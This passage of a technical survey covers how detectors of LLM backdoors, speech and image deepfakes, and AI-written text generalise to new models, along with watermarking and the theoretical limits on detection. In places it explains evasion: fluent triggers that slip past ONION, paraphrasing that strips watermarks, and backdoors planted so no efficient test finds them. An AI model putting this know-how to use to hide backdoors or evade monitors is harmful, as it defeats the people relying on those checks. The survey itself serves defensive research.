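| Adding negative remarks | 95–100% | 0–21% | 32–82% |

ConfGuard caught every refusal backdoor because refusals tend to use stock phrases, which a model can predict with high confidence. The other two behaviours usually produce more varied text.

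For those two behaviours, ConfGuard rejected more clean prompts than triggered ones in every model. In the test of backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the clean prompts were harmful requests without the trigger, which most of the models usually refused. ConfGuard probably flagged these normal refusals as signs of a backdoor and let the harmful answers through.

BEAT, another detector in the comparison, has almost the opposite weakness, as it caught almost none of the triggers that cause refusals. It adds the user's prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. On one Llama model it caught 94% of the triggers that unlock harmful answers, but on the other four models it caught only 3% to 34%.

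ONION looks for words that make a prompt less fluent and does not examine the model's behaviour. It caught 72% of the triggered prompts overall, whatever the base model. An attacker could avoid it by choosing a trigger that fits naturally into a sentence.

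## How are detectors extended to new models?

Developers usually extend a detector by training it on labelled examples from the new model. This works quickly but can make the detector worse on other models. Developers can also adapt the detector to unlabelled material, or use it to compare samples with each other. Sometimes changing the detection threshold is enough. Most of these methods need some material from the new model or a closely related one, so they cannot help on the day the new model is released.

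### Fine-tuning on the new source

FOICE, a 2024 system, synthesises a person's voice from a photograph of their face. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested four published detectors on FOICE's output, then fine-tuned each on about 4,200 FOICE clips and a larger number of genuine ones. The table shows results for speakers not in the fine-tuning data, using 687 fake clips and about 2,960 genuine ones. Each cell gives the figure before and after fine-tuning.

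| Detector | EER | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 16.3%, 0.3% | 100%, 100% | 33%, 0.7% |
| Domain-invariant detector | 27.1%, 0.2% | 46%, 100% | 0%, 0.3% |
| Vocoder-trace detector | 56.6%, 0.4% | 12%, 99.9% | 25%, 0.6% |
| TCM | 43.3%, 15.0% | 100%, 75% | 87%, 4.9% |

Three of the four became almost perfect, so FOICE's clips must contain strong traces that the detectors had not learned. (Nguyen and colleagues describe TCM as near-perfect too, but an equal error rate of 15% does not support that.)

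The detectors were also tested on SpeechT5, a text-to-speech system that was not in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, AASIST's accuracy on SpeechT5 stayed about the same and TCM's fell by nearly 10%. The vocoder-trace detector's accuracy fell from 38.7% to 3.9%, although its original training data had included fakes made with HiFi-GAN, the vocoder SpeechT5 uses. Losing earlier learning in this way is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because fine-tuning changes the weights the detector used for older fakes, and nothing in the new examples penalises errors on those fakes.

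Only the domain-invariant detector improved on SpeechT5. It is designed to separate features that many datasets share from those specific to one, which may explain the improvement. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from one detector and one unseen synthesiser.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to forgetting. The SpeechT5 figures seem to cover only fakes, so a detector that flags fewer clips overall, both genuine and fake, will score lower on them. Before fine-tuning, TCM flagged 87% of genuine clips as fake, so much of its apparent success on fakes came from flagging nearly everything.

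### When more training data hurts

Training on old and new data together is an obvious precaution against forgetting, but Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) found in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* that it can have side effects. Their detector used an XLS-R front end and was trained on ASVspoof 2019 plus fakes they made with 28 vocoders. They tried two ways of adding information from the newer ASVspoof 5 dataset. The table shows equal error rates on some of their 12 test sets and the average over all 12.

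| Test set | No ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 clips added | ASVspoof 5 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 2.12% | 3.33% | 3.19% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.26% | 13.33% | 4.34% |
| M-AILABS and MLAAD | 13.33% | 5.75% | 4.42% |
| ASVspoof 2021, hidden deepfake set | 6.09% | 3.88% | 5.06% |
| Average of 12 | 4.76% | 3.34% | 2.61% |

Adding a sample of ASVspoof 5 to the training data helped on most of these sets but hurt on In-the-Wild. Using the full training set instead of a sample raised the error rate on In-the-Wild from 6.85% to 8.52% in an otherwise identical pair of runs. The result on ASVspoof 5 itself was also surprisingly poor. A detector trained on that dataset alone did better, with an error rate of 3.57%, so including the older data had somehow hurt performance.

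Lopez and colleagues got the best average by leaving ASVspoof 5 out of the training set and using a teacher, a separate detector trained only on ASVspoof 5. The new detector typically learns to match both the teacher's scores and the labels. The teacher did not help on the hidden deepfake set. The average is a little optimistic because the researchers chose this version after comparing nine on the test sets. The detector in the first column had less varied augmentation than the other two, which may account for part of its higher average.

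The detector in the first column struggled with ASVspoof 5 mainly because it misjudged genuine clips that had been heavily compressed. It recognised nearly all the fakes, so collecting more of them would not have addressed the main problem.

### Adapting without labels

Labelled examples take time to collect, and Pangram's developers needed about two months to catch up with GPT 5.4. *Hitting a Moving Target* proposes test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from the unlabelled texts that people submit to it.

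The method depends on texts from the same language model resembling each other. In an example from the paper, two professors asked students to admit unauthorised use of AI, and a suspicious number of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". One such reply would have meant nothing, but the repetition suggested that students had used AI to write their apologies.

The main technique is positive-unlabelled learning. The detector has verified examples of one class, here human writing, and a pool of unlabelled texts that contains both classes. It works as follows:

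1. Train a classifier to tell the verified human texts from the pool.
2. Estimate how much of the pool is human, using a score so high that, by assumption, only human texts exceed it. If 10% of the verified human texts exceed it and 4% of the pool does, about 40% of the pool is human.
3. Set aside the 40% of the pool that looks most human.
4. Treat the rest of the pool as AI text, train the classifier again, and return to step 2.

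The first round of training uses contradictory examples because human texts appear in both classes. But AI texts appear only in the pool, so the detector begins to pick up the features they share.

A short calculation shows why this can work. Consider only classifiers that accept every human text as human, and let λ be the human share of the pool. Then

share of pool accepted = λ + (1 − λ) × share of AI texts accepted

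Among classifiers that accept all human text, one that accepts no AI text accepts the smallest share of the pool. The best classifier is therefore the one that accepts as little of the pool as possible while still accepting all the verified human texts. Finding it does not require knowing λ. The argument assumes that some classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, and that the human texts in the pool are like the verified ones. The pool must also contain text from the new model, or nothing trains the classifier to reject it.

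The researchers compared this method with ordinary classifiers on four older models from the RAID collection. The table's results for the ordinary classifiers are averages over three versions, each trained on one of the other models.

| New model | AI texts caught, ordinary | AI texts caught, adapted | Human texts flagged, ordinary | Human texts flagged, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62% | 97% | 6% | 10% |
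| MPT | 68% | 97% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama-chat | 73% | 99% | 8% | 5% |
| MPT-chat | 70% | 99% | 7% | 13% |

The adapted detectors caught far more AI text. Their false alarm rates were less predictable, ranging from 3% to 47% between runs for MPT-chat. On the five newer models, the adapted detectors caught about as much text as classifiers trained on labelled examples from the same model, and sometimes more. Training took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

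In the main tests with new models, half of the pool was AI text, which is more than many platforms would receive. A separate experiment kept 5,000 human sentences in the pool and varied the amount of AI text, which had been rewritten to evade detectors. The method needed only a fairly small amount of AI text to do much better than an ordinary classifier.

The method did much worse when the verified human texts and the test texts were different kinds of writing. In five such tests, the adapted detectors flagged between 33% and 87% of the human texts as AI-written. For instance, a detector whose human examples were all reviews flagged 87% of human posts from Reddit. A user therefore needs verified human writing of the same kind as the text being checked, which is hard to get now that any recent text may be partly AI-written. The researchers also tried starting from known AI text, which anyone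 can generate, but the resulting detector was worse at catching AI text.

A model whose text is in the pool is not strictly unseen, because the detector trained on that text, even though it was unlabelled. These results therefore do not show that the detector found a signature common to all language models. ConDA, a related method, trains on labelled text from one model and unlabelled text from a second. In one experiment, it worked well on the second model but poorly on other models, which suggests that such methods may not find a common signature.

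The paper also tests a lighter form of adaptation for texts that arrive in a stream. Before classifying each batch, the detector is trained to predict hidden words in it. This updates the main network but not the final classification layer, so it needs no labels or full retraining. It worked well on AI text rewritten to evade detectors, but the researchers did not test it on text from newly released models.

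### Recognising that a source is new

Detectors can also use source-specific traces deliberately. An attribution system learns to identify known generators from these traces and labels a sample "unknown" when it fits none of them. The system needs no examples from a new generator to do this.

*Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (Akhtar, Girish and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two estimates of which known generator produced a synthetic speech clip. One comes from a network that compares the clip with a learned summary of each generator, and the other from the most similar training clips. If no generator receives a combined probability of at least 0.5, the system labels the source as unseen.

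The unseen generators in the test included the commercial services ElevenLabs and PlayHT. The system's equal error rate for telling seen from unseen sources was 14.78%, compared with 19.28% for the first estimate alone and 22.83% for the second alone. These figures are for the best of the nine pretrained audio models that supplied features. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold will suit every situation and that the system cannot tell one unseen generator from another.

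A clip with an "unknown" verdict may still be genuine, since genuine speech should not resemble any of the known generators either. Once a new generator is in wide use, "unknown" is also not very informative. *Audio Deepfake Verification* (2025) points out that this kind of attribution system needs retraining before it can recognise the new generator.

### Comparing samples with each other

Verification avoids this retraining by testing whether two samples came from the same source. Voice and face recognition use the same idea. A face recogniser can compare two photographs of a person it was not trained on because it has learned how faces differ, not just what particular people look like.

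A fake detector draws its boundary between genuine and fake material before a new model exists, so the new model's traces may fall on the wrong side. Comparing samples by their traces only requires that a model's traces are similar across its own samples and different from those of other models, so it can work even if no trace is common to all fakes.

Negroni and colleagues built a system that judges whether two clips share a source, using a second network to compare their features. For unseen generators from a familiar collection, replacing that network with a simple cosine similarity raised the equal error rate from 10.5% to 18.6%. On the two other collections, the second network lowered the error rate by only two or three percentage points compared with cosine similarity, so much of what it had learned about comparing clips was specific to the first collection.

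The system also treated some clips from the same generator as coming from different ones, especially in languages such as Latvian and Hungarian. It is less reliable on shorter clips. A version trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an error rate of 14.5% on four-second clips and 24.9% on half-second clips.

Comparing neighbouring parts of a recording can also reveal a fake passage inserted into genuine speech. Negroni and colleagues slid two adjacent half-second windows along each recording and looked for sharp drops in the similarity between them. The AUROC for identifying altered recordings was 0.80 when the inserted speech came from familiar generators and 0.69 when it came from 11 unfamiliar ones.

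An investigator needs a few known samples from a new generator to check whether a clip came from it. *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) uses five reference clips per generator and takes the highest similarity between the suspect clip and any of them. If the references are known fakes, a match is evidence that the suspect clip is fake too. A mismatch is less useful, because the clip could be genuine or come from another generator.

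In *One for All*, Fei, Dai and colleagues did something similar for images without training on any AI-generated pictures. They passed real photographs through an image decoder whose layers change at random, giving more than 1.6 trillion possible designs. Each design leaves different marks in the picture's frequency spectrum. A second network learned to judge whether two pictures had passed through the same design.

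A test on actual generators compared each suspect picture with 100 from the target generator and averaged the scores. The mean AUROC was 0.94 on one collection of ten generators and 0.83 on another of nine. In the second collection, results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 varied a great deal depending on which generator it was being distinguished from, presumably because version 1.4, which was also in the test, leaves very similar marks.

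A comparison can go wrong if it relies on what the pictures show. CLIP, a general vision model, perfectly separated StyleGAN2's animal pictures from human faces made by a version of the same generator. When both sets showed human faces, one from StyleGAN2 and the other from StyleGAN3, its AUROC fell to 0.30. Fei and colleagues' method scored 0.91 on the same comparison, so it was not relying mainly on content.

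### Traces that survive fine-tuning

Investigators may have no samples from a privately fine-tuned language model. *PhantomHunter* (2025) tries to detect text from such a model through traces the model shares with its public base model.

The detector runs a passage through several public base models and records the probability that each one gives to every token. A family encoder then learns features that base models share with their fine-tuned descendants, and a final component uses these features to classify the text. The method needs training examples from the family but none from the private model itself. It extends a source-specific signature from one model to its relatives, so it might still miss a descendant of an entirely new base model.

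The strength of family traces in text is uncertain. In the RAID experiments, chat training seemed to matter more than the underlying model. But the classifiers in those experiments used only the words, and token probabilities from the base model may preserve family traces that can't be detected from the words alone.

### Resetting the threshold

Sometimes a detector still ranks fakes above genuine material and only its threshold is wrong. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of 10% and tests ten genuine clips, which score

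0.02, 0.08, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.60

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags one of the ten genuine clips, as intended. A phone company then introduces a noise filter that raises the score of every genuine and fake clip by 0.20. The AUROC does not change, but four of the genuine clips now score above 0.50, so the false positive rate is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 returns the rate to 10%.

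A new generator cannot by itself change a detector's false positive rate, because that rate depends only on genuine material. The rate changes when that material changes or when someone alters the detector, so developers need to recheck the threshold after fine-tuning or adaptation. With lie probes, however, a new subject model also changes the scores of honest replies, so even an anchored probe needs labelled honest replies from that model to set its threshold.

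Setting a threshold for a chosen false positive rate requires only genuine examples, but it can require many. If ten out of 1,000 genuine clips score above the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The FOICE study shows when changing a detector's threshold is worth trying. Before fine-tuning, AASIST caught every fake but flagged 33% of genuine clips. Its equal error rate was 16.3%, so a higher threshold could have halved the false alarms, but it would have missed about one fake in six. TCM's equal error rate was 43.3%, which is too high for any threshold to have made it useful.

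In a milder case, Lopez and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC of 0.995 and an equal error rate of 3.19% on In-the-Wild, but it was only 90.3% accurate at its threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy would have been 96.8% at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

They also tried Platt calibration, which converts each score p into

1 / (1 + exp(a + b × p))

and chooses the constants a and b to fit a labelled sample. The conversion keeps the clips in the same order, so it can improve only the results at a fixed threshold. A sample of about 1,000 files from ASVspoof 2021 was useful for some of their detectors, but calibration did not improve the best one. A sample from one collection may give the wrong constants for another, so it is safer to use recordings from the setting where the detector will work.

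## What limits apply to every signature?

The overlap between human and machine text limits how well any detector can separate them. More text from the same writer can make up for a large overlap, and developers can reduce the overlap with a watermark. In some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

### The overlap between human and machine text

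Suppose a detector checks only whether a passage contains a semicolon, and that 60% of machine passages and 40% of human passages contain one. Its best rule is to flag every passage with a semicolon, which gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. If a machine produces output x with probability M(x) and a person produces it with probability H(x), then

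TV = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

where the sum covers every possible output. The semicolon example has two outcomes, so TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no output could come from both. A detector's TPR can never exceed its FPR by more than TV. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that this limit holds even for a detector that knows both distributions perfectly.

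Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The right-hand side is the area under the line TPR = FPR + TV, which stops rising when the TPR reaches 1.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

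Even the best detector may fall short of the ceiling. In the semicolon example, the ceiling is 0.68, but the best detector's AUROC is 0.60 (counting ties as half). The formula also applies to speech, images or anything else a detector measures.

### How large is the overlap?

The bound does not show that TV is small for any current model, or that it shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks, and support this with two small experiments. In the first, they trained simple networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But the grouping hides most of the differences between texts, and none of these models had chat training,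 which seems to make text easier to detect.

TV must be at least as large as the gap between any detector's TPR and FPR. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, judges from 2026 missed 13.4% of text from 2026 models and flagged 3.6% of human text. That implies an average TV of at least 0.83 for those passages, if the judges had not seen the human passages in training. TV could be much smaller for text that someone has tried to disguise.

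A detector's failure is weaker evidence because the detector may be missing differences that exist, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Before its update, Pangram missed such differences in GPT 5.4's abstracts.

Garland also objects to treating human writing as a single distribution. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like a language model that the TV between their essays and the model's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of the model's essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' essays, or at least 7.5% of all human essays. If a university required an FPR of at most 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of the model's essays. Nobody has measured how many students write like this, so the numbers are only illustrative. The problem would remain even if language models stopped improving.

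### More text from the same source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that an investigator often has more than one passage, such as all the posts from a social media account. In the semicolon example, a detector is right 60% of the time with one passage. A majority vote over 25 independent passages from the same source is right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 passages is right about 98% of the time. As long as the two distributions differ at all, a detector can separate them almost perfectly given enough independent passages.

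Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of passages required grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving TV quadruples the number. This is really the worst case. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which the number grows only as fast as 1/TV, because one source sometimes produces an outcome that the other never does.

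The next table compares two invented features. The first is common in human text and slightly more common in machine text, and the second is a phrase that only the machine uses. The figures show roughly how many independent passages a detector needs to reach a TPR of at least 95% with an FPR of at most 5%.

| TV | Common feature | Phrase only the machine uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 29 |
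| 0.01 | 27,000 | 300 |

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. That gain is surprisingly large, because combining two independent, roughly normal scores would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81. One possible explanation is that some passages appeared in both the training and test pairs.

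Passages are often not independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so they provide less evidence than the same number of sentences from separate texts. A hundred copies of one passage provide no more evidence than a single copy. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second formula for dependent text, in which the amount of text required increases with the size of each group of related sentences and how strongly those sentences are related.

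A more serious problem arises when all the passages come from one person, because they reflect that person's habits rather than human writing in general. If someone uses semicolons in 60% of their passages, a majority vote over 101 passages will wrongly flag them about 98% of the time, and more text makes the false accusation more likely. An investigator can reduce this risk by comparing the suspect text with earlier work known to be by the same person, and Garland recommends that universities build such writing profiles.

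### Watermarks

A watermark is a signature that a developer plants in the sampling process. Probability-based tests look for predictable choices that many models make anyway, whereas a watermark test looks for choices that follow a rule the developer has added. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that works as follows:

1. Before choosing each token, use the previous token to set the starting point of a random number generator.
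2. Use the generator to label a fixed share γ of the vocabulary "green".
3. Raise the scores of the green tokens slightly, then sample as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the green lists from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If G of the T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. In one of their examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step and the passage has 36 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about nine green tokens, but this passage contains 28, so

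z = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 7.3

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a z-score of 7.4. The chance of finding so many green tokens in unwatermarked text is less than one in ten billion. If the test flags passages with a z-score above 4, its false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000 on longer texts.

Because the lists are random, the FPR hardly depends on a person's writing style, so the test largely avoids the problem that Garland describes. Repetition can still cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name will score too high unless the test counts each pair of tokens only once.

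A watermark increases the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which raises the limit on how well any detector can perform. It has little effect when the model has almost no choice of token, as in some computer code or a memorised quotation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a watermark that favours a "green" half of the vocabulary on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. A z-score threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of them, and all the misses were in the quarter of passages where the model had the least choice.

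Editing can remove a watermark. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another language model paraphrase watermarked news articles several times, the detector's true positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. They also showed that an attacker can learn a watermark's rule by querying the model many times, then write text that the detector wrongly attributes to that model.

A watermark works on any subject and needs no training examples, and a developer can add it to a new model before release. But it can only identify text from models that use it, so it is a process-level signature with source-specific reach. Anyone running a downloadable model can leave out the step that favours green tokens, so the absence of a watermark is not evidence of a human author.

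More developers are starting to watermark their models' text, partly because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text machine-identifiable. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, according to Bergmann (2026) in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*. In October, OpenAI said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can choose whether to add the watermark, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

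### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can control the model's answer to any input by making a tiny change to that input. For example, it could alter a few digits in a loan application to make a bank's model approve it.

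"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, both of which assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The first applies to any classifier when the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. No efficient test can then find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The second shows that, for some models, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers a type of network with one hidden layer and models trained with random Fourier features, an older machine-learning method.

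*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to some deep networks. The proof requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs within a limited range, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which nobody else can do efficiently.

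In this case, the total variation distance (TV) between the weights of honest and backdoored networks is small, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester who has only the weights. If TV were 0.02, no test could have a balanced accuracy above 51%. The tester can rarely collect more samples either, because a client usually has only one model to examine.

Neither result covers today's large language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

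The proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training process. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data, and practical scanners look for the side effects of doing so. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples cannot give the trigger rule this kind of protection. If a model learns the rule by training on those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, so the proof does not show that anyone could detect the backdoor in the first place.

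Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers correctly except on a few inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers. Each request looks random, so it will probably avoid the bad inputs, and a majority vote over several attempts makes an error even less likely. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, so they do not provide a way to clean a language model.

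### What access to a model's internals changes

The overlap between human and machine text limits only detectors that read outputs. A model computes its outputs from its activations, and different activations can produce identical outputs, as with the identically worded true and false denials that Al Zami and colleagues partly separated. The TV bound still applies to probes, but the relevant overlap is between the activations for lies and those for honest replies. Access to a model's internals does not help with a passage of unknown origin, because the investigator does not have the activations that produced it.

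The first result of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applies only to testers who cannot see inside the model. Their second result and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues also apply to testers who can read every weight, but only for the kinds of model the proofs cover. All three results concern testers who have no input that activates the backdoor. They do not rule out a monitor that detects unusual activations when someone uses the backdoor.
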